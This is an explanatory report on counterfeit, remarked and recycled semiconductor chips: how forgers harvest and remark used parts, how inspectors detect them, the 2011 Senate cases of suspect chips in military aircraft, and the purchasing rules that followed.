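# Counterfeit, remarked and recycled chips: how they are passed off as genuine and how they are caught

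## What identifies a chip, and the ways that identity is falsified

A counterfeit chip is a semiconductor part whose real identity or history differs from what its markings, serial number or papers state. Some counterfeits are empty housings with no circuit inside. Many more are genuine chips that have been misrepresented. A recycler may have pulled the part off a scrapped circuit board and sold it as new, or a dealer may have put the marking of an expensive grade on a cheap one. Much of the later literature uses the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010), a US Commerce Department survey of 387 companies and military organizations. That definition covers unauthorized copies, parts that don't meet the maker's specification, parts that came from someone other than the maker, defective or used parts sold as new or working, and parts with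 false markings or documents.

### The parts of a chip

A chip starts as one of hundreds or thousands of identical circuits on a wafer, a thin round slice of silicon or a similar material. *Winning the Battle Against Counterfeit Semiconductor Products* (2013), a white paper from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of US chip makers, describes the next steps. The factory saws the wafer into pieces called dies. Machines fix each die to a metal frame or a very small circuit board, connect it with wires 25 microns thick or less, and enclose the result in a housing, usually moulded plastic, called the package. Metal pins, also called leads, or small balls of solder outside the package connect the die to the product's circuit board. Some newer chips omit most of the housing and have solder bumps directly on the die.

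The maker then tests every part, destroys the failures, and sometimes sorts the rest into grades by performance. It tests most commercial parts at room temperature or around 70 °C, while automotive and military parts often have to work at −55 °C and +125 °C as well. After testing, a laser engraves the maker's logo, the part number, the grade and the production codes on the top of the package. A grade can therefore be only a record of a test result, and two dies of different grades may look the same under any microscope.

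### Four sources of identity

To identify a chip, a buyer can read the marking on the package or a number stored inside the chip, examine how the chip is built, or look at the papers that came with it.

A chip's marking typically gives the manufacturer, part number and grade, along with a date code and a lot code that identify when the part was made and in which batch. A forger can grind or coat the surface and engrave a different marking, so a correct marking is weak evidence that the chip is genuine. Errors in the marking are more useful for identifying counterfeits. *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance*, a university lecture (Tehranipoor, 2018), lists invalid lot codes and several date codes within one lot among the signs of a counterfeit.

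The device identifier is a model or serial number that software can read. Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor explain in *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* that the maker usually writes a chip's unique number after fabrication, with a laser or by blowing tiny electrical fuses, into memory that can be written only once. To check the number, the buyer needs a list of the numbers the maker issued. A match shows that the number is real, but not that the maker gave it to this chip. Guin, Huang and colleagues warn in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* that reverse-engineering tools now let an attacker read even an encrypted number out of a part. An ordinary serial number also doesn't change with use, so it cannot distinguish a new chip from a worn one. Researchers have therefore proposed on-chip counters that log running time in write-once memory. Many chips have no identifier at all. A maker can add one to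 a new design, but changing a design already in production means paying for new masks, the stencils that pattern the silicon.

Physical construction means the die, the wires, the frame and the materials of the package. It is the hardest of the four to fake from scratch, since making a die takes a chip factory. Tehranipoor tells inspectors to check the die for the maker's name and logo, a die part number, the mask's identification number and the year of design. A die that matches in all of these is good evidence of who designed the circuit, but it is poor evidence of grade or prior use and does not show that the package is original. The Semiconductor Industry Association describes counterfeiters who take dies out of old plastic packages and seal them into new airtight ones, which sell for much more. These new packages show no sanding or re-marking because nobody has altered them. Inspectors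 can see the die's markings only by opening the package, a process called decapsulation that destroys the sample.

Papers include certificates of conformance (the seller's statement that the part meets its specification), test reports, shipping labels and the record of who bought from whom. They bear most directly on a part's history. According to SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard*, no amount of testing can confirm that a part is authentic; that would take an unbroken chain of custody. But a forger can also produce papers, or attach real papers to the wrong lot. Two works that share an author disagree about how easily a buyer can catch this. Guin and colleagues say verification is often difficult, because the manufacturer may no longer hold records for old parts. Tehranipoor rates forged documents easy to detect, since the originals usually exist somewhere. Both are probably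 right about different parts, because a manufacturer can check the papers for a chip in current production but may have no records for one discontinued twenty years ago.

### Substitution

Most chip counterfeiting is a substitution attack, in which someone replaces a genuine chip with another object that passes the identity check. If the receiving clerk only compares the characters on the package with the order form, any object with the right characters on top will pass.

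Selling a used chip as new is also a substitution attack, even though the silicon is genuine, because the buyer ordered an unused part with its whole working life ahead of it. A used chip with a fresh marking looks new, and it passes a short functional test because it still works. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Hidden Dangers of Chop-Shop Electronics*, recycled parts only have to pass a few tests along the supply chain, and those tests are usually meant to find accidental defects. Wear from earlier use shortens the chip's remaining life, and the heat and force of removing it from the old board can cause damage that takes months to turn into a failure.

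ERAI is a private company that collects reports of suspect parts from the electronics trade. In *2025 Annual Report*, Akhoundov found that 24% of the suspect counterfeits reported to ERAI that year had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one. Akhoundov thinks the true share of passes is higher, because companies often leave successful tests out of their reports.

### Seven types of counterfeit

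The usual classification of counterfeit chips comes from Guin, Tehranipoor and their colleagues. Its types overlap, and a recycled part is very often remarked as well.

- Recycled: someone removes a chip from used equipment and sells it as new. Guin and colleagues show an Intel chip with the imprint of a heat sink still on its package.
- Remarked: a forger replaces the original marking with a false one, to raise the price or to make a mixed batch look uniform. The Semiconductor Industry Association gives the case of old packages containing lead that now have lead-free markings. An assembler who trusts the marking may solder them at up to 260 °C, when their materials only had to survive about 235 °C, and crack them.
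- Overproduced: a contract factory makes more chips than the designer ordered and sells the surplus. It might, for instance, under-report how many good dies each wafer yielded.
- Out-of-specification or defective: a part that failed the maker's tests reaches the market when it should have gone to destruction. Tehranipoor points out that a chip may fail one test pattern out of several thousand and still run normally for days or months.
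- Cloned: someone copies the design, by reverse engineering or from stolen files. Chakraborty and Forte, in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, cite Chinese copies of the Hondata s300, an engine-tuning module for Honda cars, which set random limits on engine speed and sometimes kept the car from starting.
- Forged documentation: the papers misrepresent the part. Heinichen, in *When Documentation Becomes THE Risk*, recounts how a contract manufacturer gave customers test reports in the name of an independent laboratory, which then confirmed that it had never tested the parts. The manufacturer blamed its distributor.
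- Tampered: someone alters the chip so that it fails on cue, leaks information or misbehaves in some other way. In 2011 investigators found 40 forged payment cards, each with a second chip wired to a stolen genuine one; Chakraborty and Forte put the loss at about €600,000.

Recycled and remarked parts are the most commonly reported counterfeits. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey covering 2005 to 2008, used parts remarked as a higher grade were the largest group of counterfeit microcircuits, followed by non-working fakes. Among simpler components such as capacitors and diodes, non-working fakes were the most common. Unauthorized factory overruns were reported so rarely that the Bureau left them off its charts.

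The academic literature gives a stronger figure, which deserves some suspicion. The 2014 survey by Guin and colleagues attributes more than 80% of counterfeit incidents to recycled and remarked parts together. Tehranipoor gives more than 80% for recycled parts alone, and Chakraborty and Forte give 80 to 90% for the same category, citing a 2010 work by Kessler and Sharpe. These look like the same number applied to different categories. It also covers only the counterfeits that somebody noticed. A resurfaced package has scratches and traces of old lettering, but an overproduced chip is made from the same masks as the genuine one, so a buyer can hardly tell them apart. Recycled and remarked parts therefore make up most of the counterfeits people catch, but nobody knows their share of all those in circulation.

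### The route to the buyer, and why old parts are a problem

Manufacturers sell chips directly to some customers and through authorized distributors, whose contracts oblige them to buy only from the manufacturer. The chips then go to companies that assemble circuit boards or build finished equipment. Independent distributors and brokers, who make up the open market, have no such contract. They buy from many suppliers, including one another, and some of their stock began with scrap dealers who strip chips from discarded electronics. A part can pass through half a dozen or more intermediaries before it ends up in a product. Each vouches for the part to the next, and IEEE Spectrum notes that a dishonest recycler often needs to fool only one of them.

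Unauthorized distributors are a much riskier source of chips than authorized ones. In the Bureau of Industry and Security survey, 44 of the 53 unauthorized distributors had encountered counterfeits, compared with 10 of the 45 authorized ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association maintains that buying through authorized sources is the only way to be sure a part is genuine. Its members profit from that advice, but the survey also suggests that authorized sources are safer. Counterfeits still reach some authorized distributors. Returned goods are one likely route, and the Bureau advises companies to test returns and buy-backs before putting them into stock.

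Buyers go to brokers anyway, mostly because they need something the manufacturer no longer makes. The Bureau cites the F-15 fighter, which entered service in 1975 and was due to fly well beyond 2010, while a commercial electronic part may stay in production for as little as two years. When a manufacturer discontinues a chip, it generally gives customers at least six months to place last orders. An operator who runs out after that can redesign the circuit board, which is slow and expensive, or look for leftover stock, possibly from an unknown seller. Authorized companies that buy up discontinued stock or make old designs under licence are a safer source, but the Semiconductor Industry Association complains that many purchasers do not know they exist.

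Obsolescence explains only part of the trade. The Bureau's respondents encountered more counterfeits of parts still in production than of discontinued ones, although the discontinued share rose from 34% in 2005 to 43% in 2008. An ERAI representative told SMT007 Magazine (2024) that over half of the parts reported to ERAI in 2023 were not obsolete, whereas Akhoundov counts 60% of the 748 parts reported in 2025 as obsolete and 36% as active. Nearly half of the 2025 reports came from independent distributors and only 4% from chip manufacturers, so the mix partly reflects what open-market traders were buying. Shortages also make current parts worth counterfeiting, because strong demand lengthens waiting times and raises prices.

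### How to judge a test

A test's detection rate is the share of counterfeits it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of genuine parts it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a test that rejects every part has a perfect detection rate.

Suppose a test has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and a buyer runs it on 1,000 chips, 100 of them fake. It flags 90 fakes and 45 genuine chips, so two-thirds of the rejected chips are counterfeit. If only 10 of the 1,000 are fake, the same test flags 9 fakes and about 50 genuine chips, so most of the rejected chips are genuine. The usefulness of a test therefore also depends on where the chips came from.

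Many tests also need a reference part, a chip known to be genuine, for comparison. Reference parts are hardest to get for obsolete chips, where buyers need them most. When none is available, Guin and colleagues recommend comparing X-ray images of parts from the same lot. This exposes a part that differs from the rest but helps little if the whole lot is fake in the same way. Some electrical methods need many genuine samples to establish normal behavior, and they doubt that this is practical for chips already on the market.

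Measuring either rate also requires knowing which parts are fake, which is rarely certain for chips from the open market. Laboratories normally conclude only that a part is "suspect counterfeit". The Bureau of Industry and Security counted suspected and confirmed cases together because some companies could not afford the testing needed to establish whether a part was counterfeit.

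## How used chips are cleaned, resurfaced and given new markings, and what it costs

One of the most detailed public accounts of how used chips are made to look new comes from Thomas Sharpe, vice president of SMT Corporation, a Connecticut company that finds and tests obsolete parts and sells them to defense and aerospace firms. In July 2008, Sharpe toured the electronics market in Shenzhen, in southern China, and the next day went to Shantou, a city in the same province with a large trade in discarded electronics. Sharpe (2011) described the trip to a US Senate committee in *Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the U.S. Military Supply Chain*.

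Few other outsiders have seen the work and described it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's investigators never saw it, because China refused them entry in 2011, according to the hearing record, *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2012). The chairman, Senator Carl Levin, drew partly on Sharpe when he described the process at the hearing. BusinessWeek also reported from the Shantou area in 2008, and its article, which Senator John McCain quoted at the hearing, agrees with Sharpe on most points. The description that follows therefore rests mainly on two independent eyewitness reports, both now old.

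### Taking chips off old boards

The process starts with scrap circuit boards. Sharpe saw piles of them in Shantou that had supposedly just arrived from the United States. Evertiq's *Re-tagged semiconductors common in China* (2008), a trade-news item about a BusinessWeek film, describes a worker heating old PC motherboards over coal in a metal bucket. The heat melts the solder and loosens the chips. Pulling a chip off often bends its leads, and old solder sticks to them. Guin and colleagues list bent leads and leftover material among the signs an inspector can find at less than tenfold magnification.

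Heat damage inside the chip is much harder to see. The chip maker Xilinx told the committee that it would be "next to impossible" to estimate how much life such a part has left.

The chips are washed next. Sharpe watched people wash chips in a river and dry them on the bank. Others emptied nylon sacks of chips onto the pavement and let the monsoon rain clean them. Static and damp can both ruin chips, so SMT's own warehouse has antistatic floors and a dehumidification system. River water can leave dirt or corrosion on the metal, but static damage and moisture trapped in the plastic usually don't show on the outside.

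Slides that SMT Corporation prepared after the trip show workers separating the dried parts by type, partly with sieves. A worker who sorts by shape and lettering mixes chips from different years and factories. This mixing is one of the more useful signs of a counterfeit lot, because a genuine lot comes from a single production run. Guin and colleagues reproduce X-ray images of parts from one lot in which the dies are two different sizes. BAE Systems, a maker of aircraft equipment, found that parts in a suspect lot of Xilinx chips differed in outside dimensions when they should have been virtually identical.

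### Making them look new

Up to this point a dealer could still sell the chips honestly as used parts, but false markings make it possible to resell them as new. People in Shantou told Sharpe that they saw the whole business as a green initiative that put discarded parts back to use.

A worker first sands the old marking off. Lu Weilong, the owner of a parts business near Shantou, told BusinessWeek that employees there sanded used commercial chips and relabelled them as military ones. He said the dates on the chips were entirely fake. The chips came from boards made in the 1980s and 1990s, but customers wanted chips made after 2000. SMT's slides give the example of a batch of parts from 1997 with markings from 2006.

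Sanding leaves fine scratches. If it does not reach the bottom of the old lettering, faint "ghost" characters remain below the new ones. Sanding can also wear away the shallow dimples that the mould leaves in a plastic package. Some forgers etch new dimples, but lines on the floor of a dimple reveal the etching.

To hide the scratches, the forger may coat the sanded surface with a black material that resembles the original plastic, which is called blacktopping. Careless work leaves the surface uneven, but a better coating can look right until an inspector applies a solvent. SMT's slides include an example in which this test revealed a different part number and date code.

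The forger then prints or engraves the new marking. Levin described the equipment as state of the art and said the result looks brand new to the naked eye. The traces left at this step are mostly mistakes in the marking. *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* (Das, 2026) shows a counterfeit Motorola microcontroller with the wrong part number and no country of origin, and another chip with a smeared logo. Analog Devices' *Counterfeit ICs* has an example in which the forger misspelled the company's name but apparently got everything else right. Such errors help inspectors, but a forger with one genuine chip to copy from can correct them at almost no cost. A marking that resists wiping is also weak evidence that a chip is genuine. In one of SMT's examples, the forger's laser engraving was still visible after inspectors had removed the coating it was cut through.

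Workers also straighten the leads and cover the old solder with fresh plating. If removal has badly damaged the leads, they can solder on replacements and plate over the join. Guin and colleagues show a counterfeit part on which this false plating is peeling off.

The last step is packing. SMT photographed a district of Shantou where people refurbished, remarked and repackaged chips on the ground floor and lived upstairs. Its slides also show a box from a counterfeit factory and a forged copy of a chip maker's logo beside a real one. Many small parts come on reels of tape with a pocket for each part. Levin told the hearing that forgers cut up a reel of genuine parts and splice the pieces into the beginning, middle and end of several counterfeit reels, because buyers usually test parts from those places. The splices can be a warning sign to anyone who unwinds the whole reel.

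### What a counterfeit costs its buyer

Sharpe's interpreter said that 30 to 40% of the parts brokers sold in the Shenzhen market were counterfeit. According to the interpreter, local brokers and manufacturers knowingly bought the counterfeits because they cost about 70% less than genuine parts, and accepted that up to 15% might not work at all.

All of these numbers are hearsay. Sharpe did not count or test anything in the market, and the testimony gives no basis for the interpreter's figures. The interpreter's first figure applies only to brokers in one market, while Guin and colleagues cite an estimate that counterfeits make up around 1% of all semiconductor sales. Both figures could be true, since most chips never pass through a Shenzhen broker.

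If the interpreter was right about prices, counterfeits were cheaper than genuine chips even after counting the dead ones. Suppose a genuine chip costs $10 and a counterfeit costs $3. A hundred counterfeits cost $300, and if 15 of them are dead, the buyer pays about $3.53 for each of the 85 that work, or 35% of the genuine price. On price alone, genuine chips would be the better buy only if more than 70% of the counterfeits were dead.

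This calculation assumes that dead chips cost nothing to find. Eighty-five genuine chips would have cost $850, so the buyer has saved $550 but has 15 dead chips. The saving disappears if each of those costs more than about $37 to find and replace, or 3.7 times the price of a genuine chip. A manufacturer that tests chips before soldering them may spend far less, but one that discovers the fault in a finished product could easily spend more. The calculation also leaves out chips that work at first and fail later. The trade therefore makes most sense for fairly expensive chips that are easy to test, or for buyers who can pass the failures on to someone else.

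The interpreter's account also suggests that resellers earn the most. A local buyer who pays $3 knows what the chip is, but sellers told brokers outside China that the same goods were new factory stock. Anyone who buys at the local price and resells at close to $10 can therefore keep most of the difference. The workshop that sanded and marked the chip gets part of the $3.

### What a false marking costs to make

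There seems to be no reliable public price for the marking equipment in these workshops or for remarking a chip, and Sharpe's testimony contains neither. The gain is just as hard to measure, because it requires the prices of the commercial and military versions of the same chip on the same date. No reliable pair appears to have been published, so any exact ratio of cost to gain would be a guess.

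The price of the cheapest counterfeited chips sets a rough upper limit on the cost of marking. A NASA training course (2015) attributes 82% of counterfeit reports to integrated circuits and gives a price range of $0.10 to $100. If a 10-cent chip is worth faking, the scrap, labor, marking and profit must together come to less than 10 cents, or 3 cents at the 70% discount that Sharpe heard about. This estimate is weak because the NASA price range appears on a slide with no explanation of whose prices it covers, but it suggests that a marking costs cents rather than dollars.

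The upper limit on the cost of the earlier steps is better documented. SMT's slides from the 2008 trip show harvested capacitors, about a millimetre long, that cost half a cent each new from an authorized distributor. The slides that SMT Corporation (2011) showed the Senate give the new price of a harvested part as a quarter of a cent. Whichever price is right, removing, washing and sorting such a part must cost a fraction of a cent, or nobody would bother. This is a little uncertain, because the capacitors may come loose when workers heat a board to remove more valuable chips. Capacitors this small also normally carry no marking, so their price can't be used to estimate the cost of forging one.

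For valuable chips, the main expense may well be the chip itself. A forger who upgrades a new commercial chip to a military grade must first buy the commercial chip, and gains only the difference between the two prices. Used chips also have a market price, which can move quickly. *Memory Cost Drop Halves Price of Used Smartphones for Recycling* (Nan, 2026) reports that recyclers in Shenzhen cut what they paid for old phones by 45 to 50% in April 2026, after a sharp fall in the price of memory chips. Recyclers can remove the memory from those phones and legitimately sell it as used, so a forger has to outbid honest buyers for the same scrap.

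### How forgers responded to tests

Sharpe told the Senate about three techniques that SMT had documented, all designed, in Sharpe's view, to evade the inspections then in use. Sharpe's dates are when SMT warned its customers and the Defense Department, so forgers may have been using the techniques for some time before then.

The standard test for a false coating was to wipe the package with acetone, which dissolved ordinary blacktopping and stained the swab. SMT's early slides include a baked-on coating that inspectors had to scrape away. In August 2009, SMT reported a coating that acetone did not affect and that looked just like the manufacturer's finish.

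SMT Corporation then tested a stronger solvent, an industrial product for dissolving cured plastics, and reported the results in *Dynasolve 750 Testing* (2010). The company soaked similar genuine and counterfeit parts at temperatures from 80 to 180 °C, in five-degree steps, for up to an hour each. Forty-five minutes at 105 °C consistently removed the new coating from counterfeit parts and exposed the sanding marks below, but left the finish on genuine parts in place. At 140 °C the solvent damaged a part known to be good. Based on ultrasound images taken before and after the soak, the company advised treating the test as destructive even at 105 °C.

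NASA later tried the same recipe, with worse results, on parts it had every reason to trust. Shacka (2013), in *Evaluation of Solvent Resistance Tests*, took nine types of component that NASA had kept since buying them, and exposed one sample of each type to each of four solvents. Acetone harmed none of them. The hot Dynasolve soak lifted or dissolved some of the package on seven of the nine, including all five types of chip. Shacka singles out one of the seven, a resistor that partly dissolved, as a probable false alarm. The other six are also a concern, because inspectors look for package damage in this test.

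One sample of each type is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and different package materials may explain why SMT's genuine parts survived. Still, the acetone-proof coating clearly made inspection more expensive. A quick wipe with a swab was no longer conclusive, and the replacement test took 45 minutes, used up the sample and could wrongly identify a genuine chip as counterfeit.

In June 2011 SMT reported a way to remove the maker's marking without having to recoat the chip. A solvent test for blacktopping cannot detect such a part because it has no blacktopping. Sharpe did not tell the Senate how the process worked, but it may have been microblasting, which Guin and colleagues described in 2014. Microblasting uses compressed air to fire a fine powder at the package, which strips off both the marking and the scratches from earlier use. The powder can be aluminium oxide, sodium bicarbonate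 or glass beads, depending on the package type. To detect microblasting, inspectors need a magnification of at least 200 times, or instruments that identify the surface material. SMT's slides for the Senate compare suspect and genuine surfaces at a magnification of 5,000 times.

The third technique removed and reconditioned the top surface of ceramic packages. SMT announced it on November 7, 2011, the day before the hearing. Ceramic is common in military-grade parts, so the technique extended clean resurfacing to some of the most expensive chips on the open market.

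Forgers may have developed these methods in response to the tests. Sharpe was sure that they were monitoring what inspectors could detect, and the order of events fits. But a process without recoating also saves the forger a step, so it might have spread even if nobody had used acetone. SMT also sells testing, which gives it a reason to stress how quickly the threat changes. Vivek Kamath, who bought parts as the head of the supply chain at the defense contractor Raytheon, shared Sharpe's impression. He told the committee that by the time Raytheon had worked out how to test for a counterfeit, the forgers had found a way around the test.

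In *Clones*, a June 2014 conference talk, Sharpe warned of parts made from scratch with the markings of major manufacturers. Some could pass both a visual inspection of the package and electrical tests against the maker's data sheet. Clones have no earlier markings or wear from earlier use, so inspectors won't find the traces of recycling described above.

Much less is publicly known about when later techniques appeared. Das, who has chaired a yearly symposium on counterfeit parts at the University of Maryland since 2007, says that its focus moved from visual inspection to test standards around 2013, and since 2020 towards tampered hardware and automated detection. SMT was due to speak there again in 2026, about advanced detection techniques. Only attendees and members of the university's research consortium can see the full presentations. This may keep useful information from forgers, but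 it also means that outsiders can't date newer techniques as precisely as Sharpe's first three.

Test standards give indirect evidence that some forgers no longer leave sanding marks, since laboratories would otherwise have little need for the finer surface examinations now being added to them. A revision of AS6171, the main standard for laboratories, was still awaiting release in April 2026. It adds methods that examine a surface in much finer detail than an ordinary microscope can, including scanning electron microscopy, laser scanning microscopy and X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy, which identifies the chemical elements in the outermost few nanometres.

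The older trade has continued alongside the newer methods. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that police in Shenzhen had broken up a ring after a four-month investigation. The group allegedly resurfaced discarded chips, polished the markings with lasers, relabelled the chips as high-specification parts from Infineon, Texas Instruments and other Western companies, and sold them through shell companies posing as foreign agents. Apart from the lasers, this is close to what Sharpe described from 2008.

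## Counterfeit parts in military equipment, and the buying rules that followed

The hearing at which Sharpe described the Shantou workshops was part of a Senate Armed Services Committee investigation into counterfeit electronics in American weapons, announced in March 2011. Committee staff asked a number of large defense contractors and some of their test laboratories to list the suspected counterfeits they had found over two years. The companies reported about 1,800 cases, covering a million parts. The staff selected about 100 of these cases and traced each one back through its sellers. More than 70% led to China, and most of the rest led to Canada and Britain, which were resale points for Chinese parts.

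In an earlier count, the Commerce Department's 2010 survey, respondents reported 3,868 counterfeit incidents in 2005 and 9,356 in 2008, and named China as a source nearly five times as often as any other country. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Counterfeit Military Parts?*, 39% of respondents had come across counterfeits, and most of the Defense Department's organizations had no policy for keeping them out.

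### What the counts measure

Both numbers count discoveries, and neither comes with the number of parts inspected, so they don't show what share of military parts is counterfeit. The Commerce count rose by 142% in three years. Either a growing trade in fakes or more inspection could have caused that rise, since organizations without a counterfeit policy could have greatly increased their checks.

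The Senate's count of a million parts averages about 550 per case. A laboratory usually tests a few parts from a lot and then treats the whole lot as suspect, so the million probably includes many parts that nobody examined, some of which may have been genuine.

The finding about China is firmer, because the Commerce survey and the Senate staff reached it in different ways. The exact figure of 70% is less reliable. The staff chose which cases to trace, and they could trace parts back only to the last seller who answered questions. A trader in Shenzhen, for example, may have bought the parts from someone else.

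### Three aircraft, traced seller by seller

The hearing covered three cases in detail. In each, a part passed from a seller in Shenzhen through at least one American company before it was installed.

| Aircraft and suspect part | Earliest seller found | Later sellers, in order | Company that installed the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SH-60B helicopter: transistors in the night-vision system | Huajie Electronics, Shenzhen | Pivotal Electronics (UK), E-Warehouse (California), Thomson Broadcast (Massachusetts), Technology Conservation Group | Texas Spectrum Electronics, a supplier to Raytheon |
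| C-27J transport plane: memory chips in cockpit displays | Hong Dark Electronic Trade, Shenzhen | Global IC Trading Group (California) | L-3 Display Systems |
| P-8A patrol plane: a chip in the ice detector | An affiliate of A Access Electronics, Shenzhen | Abacus Technologies (Florida), Tandex Test Labs (California) | BAE Systems, a supplier to Boeing |

The SH-60B is a Navy helicopter that hunts submarines and ships. Its infrared camera lets the crew see at night and contains the laser that guides its Hellfire missiles. The suspect transistors were in three filters that protect the camera from electrical interference. Technology Conservation Group, which recycles electronics and sells parts, had received them in 72 pounds of surplus that Thomson Broadcast sent it as scrap. The transistors seemed to be in their original packaging, so the company sold them as new to Texas Spectrum in July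 2010.

Inspections at other companies caught these transistors. After the sale to Texas Spectrum, Technology Conservation Group offered parts from the same lot to two more customers, and both refused them because of their condition. One customer hired a laboratory, which judged the parts suspect counterfeit and told Technology Conservation Group, but Technology Conservation Group did not tell Texas Spectrum. Raytheon learned of the problem only from the Senate investigation. By the time of the hearing, one of the three cameras had gone to the USS Gridley, a warship in the Pacific. Fairchild Semiconductor, whose name was on the transistors, told the committee it did not believe it had made them.

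A rising failure rate exposed counterfeit memory chips in the C-27J's displays. These show the pilot engine status, fuel use and warnings, and a failed chip could blank the screen. The suppliers in China had picked 18 sample chips for the distributor to test. The samples were authentic, and the suppliers then sold another 10,000 chips for use by L-3, whose procedures let it accept them without further tests. In June 2010 one of the chips failed on an aircraft in service. In November L-3 Display Systems noticed that the chip's failure rate had risen from 8.5% to 27%, and sent the failed chip and others from the lot to a laboratory, which found several abnormalities, including blacktopping. By then L-3 had installed chips from the lot in more than 500 displays for the C-27J, two other Air Force transports and a Marine Corps helicopter.

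L-3's failure figures also show that its testing could do little to catch a fake. At a failure rate of 27%, nearly three-quarters of the chips still worked, so L-3 would have shipped most of the suspect lot if it had relied on functional tests alone. Levin did not tell the hearing how many chips these rates covered, or whether the 27% rate covered genuine chips as well as suspect ones.

L-3 Display Systems had already found another counterfeit lot from Hong Dark a year earlier, in October 2009. In late 2010 Global IC warned it about a third lot, some of which was in displays meant for EA-6B aircraft, but L-3 sent those parts for testing only after the committee's staff asked about them in 2011. Altogether, more than 28,000 parts from Hong Dark reached L-3 divisions. At least 14,000 were suspect, and nobody knew whether the others were genuine or which equipment they were in. The Air Force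 later put Hong Dark's total at about 84,000 suspect parts across the military supply chain, according to IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry*.

In December 2009, an ice-detection module for the P-8A, a Navy patrol plane built from a Boeing 737, stopped working on Boeing's flight line. A chip had fallen out of its socket and was rattling around inside the module. It was a discontinued Xilinx field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit the buyer configures. BAE Systems found that this chip and dozens of others from the same lot were used parts that someone had probably sanded and remarked. Many had bent leads, which might explain why one came loose.

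BAE had hired Tandex, a test laboratory, to find about 300 of the chips and screen them for signs of counterfeiting. Tandex screened the first 50 and sent on the other 250 or so without inspecting them. According to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components*, seven modules with suspect chips were on commercial 737s, whose operators also had to be told.

In a fourth case, Honeywell bought memory chips from an independent distributor and put them in mission computers for THAAD, a missile that intercepts other missiles. Lockheed Martin supplied the computers to the Missile Defense Agency, which learned in September 2010 that the chips were suspect. If the chips had failed, the missile would probably have failed too. The repair cost the government nearly $2.7 million.

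### How the fakes came to light

In the three aircraft cases, the company that installed the part did not catch it on arrival. A failure exposed the fakes in the C-27J and the P-8A, and a Senate inquiry exposed those in the SH-60B. Levin credited Honeywell and Lockheed with reporting the THAAD chips themselves, but did not explain what made them suspicious.

These cases show that a counterfeit that gets past inspection on arrival can stay in place for months, and that the warning can then take even longer to reach the military. They can't be used to measure how often inspection on arrival works, because the committee was looking for counterfeits inside finished equipment, and a part that inspectors reject on arrival never gets that far. The 1,800 cases may well include many such rejections.

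BAE told Boeing about the P-8A chips in January 2010 and recommended replacing them. Boeing told the Navy 19 months later, on August 17, 2011, and only after the committee had asked. Boeing's message called the chip a "reworked part". L-3 Display Systems told its customer, Alenia, about the memory chips soon after discovering them in November 2010. The Air Force got no notice about the C-27J until September 19, 2011, the day before the committee's staff was due to meet its program office. Raytheon wrote to the Navy about the SH-60B on September 8, 2011, about 14 months after Texas Spectrum had bought the transistors.

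In the C-27J and P-8A cases, the company that found the counterfeit part reported it, but a company higher up the supply chain did not pass the report on. L-3 Integrated Systems, which held the Air Force contract for the C-27J, said it learned of the problem from the committee, although a sister division had discovered it.

Some of the people involved also doubted that used parts were dangerous. The Boeing engineer who decided how to handle the P-8A chips told the committee that many used parts are about as reliable as new ones. L-3's chief engineer for the C-27J said that testing would reveal whether a part worked. General Patrick O'Reilly, the director of the Missile Defense Agency, answered that a counterfeit can pass every production test and still fail later. L-3's experience supports O'Reilly. Its suspect chips got through production into hundreds of displays, and at least one chip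 of the same type failed in service. Boeing's engineer may still have been right about many used parts, but nobody can tell from the outside which ones are reliable.

### Section 818

Within weeks, the Senate approved an amendment to the annual defense bill, on November 29, 2011, and President Obama signed the bill on December 31. Section 818 required defense contractors to buy electronic parts from "trusted suppliers" whenever possible and to report any part they suspected of being counterfeit. It also directed the Department of Homeland Security to work out how to target suspect imports, and made intentional trafficking in counterfeit military goods a specific crime. ERAI, the company that collects reports of suspect parts, keeps a summary of the section and its later amendments.

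The Defense Department issued a counterfeit-prevention policy in April 2013 and changed its contract rules in May 2014, nearly two and a half years after the law. The most thorough check on the results is *Counterfeit Parts*, by the Government Accountability Office (2016). GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials and seven large contractors and reviewed five years of counterfeit reports.

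Under the 2014 rules, large contractors must run a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeit parts, report suspect parts within 60 days, and include the same requirements in their subcontracts. The rules apply to companies under the government's cost accounting standards, generally those with at least $50 million in government contracts. Contracts reserved for small businesses are exempt.

Section 818 also stopped contractors from charging the government for replacing counterfeits. If it had been in force in 2010, Honeywell or Lockheed would probably have paid for the THAAD repair. Congress soon allowed exceptions. As the department first applied them, a contractor could recover its costs only if it had an approved detection system, the government had supplied the part, and the contractor had reported the problem within 60 days. The THAAD chips would not have met the second condition,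 because Honeywell bought them from a distributor. A 2015 amendment widened the exceptions.

### Trusted suppliers and the standards

Under the buying rules, a contractor should buy from the original manufacturer or an authorized distributor, and use an independent distributor only when neither has the part. Two standards from SAE International give the details. AS5553, which the Defense Department adopted in 2009, is for companies that build equipment, and ranks sources of supply by risk. AS6081, from November 2012, is for distributors. The Defense Logistics Agency supplies about 90% of the military's repair parts. It told GAO that it did not use AS5553, because that standard suits equipment builders, and instead relied on AS6081 and a related standard for other materials.

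The term "trusted supplier" proved hard to define. An amendment in the 2016 defense act let contractors choose trusted suppliers, subject to the department's approval. The next year's act replaced the term with "suppliers that meet anticounterfeiting requirements". The change makes sense because a supplier's type is a poor guide to what it does. BAE bought its P-8A chips from a test laboratory, which sounds safer than a broker, and still received about 250 that nobody had checked.

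Contractors and defense agencies told GAO that they were encountering fewer counterfeits under the rules, partly because they had become stricter about which independent distributors they used. That is plausible, since GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) had used undercover purchases to show how easily a careless buyer could get suspect parts online. However, the contractors and agencies were themselves responsible for reducing counterfeits, so their accounts are not independent evidence that the rules worked.

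The rest of GAO's evidence is about procedures. All seven contractors had a detection system, though at least three had one before the rules required it. Among suppliers the department's contract-management agency had reviewed by late 2015, about 80% had a process for tracing parts and about 70% had one for reporting and quarantining counterfeits. The agency had not yet checked any individual contract against the 2014 rule.

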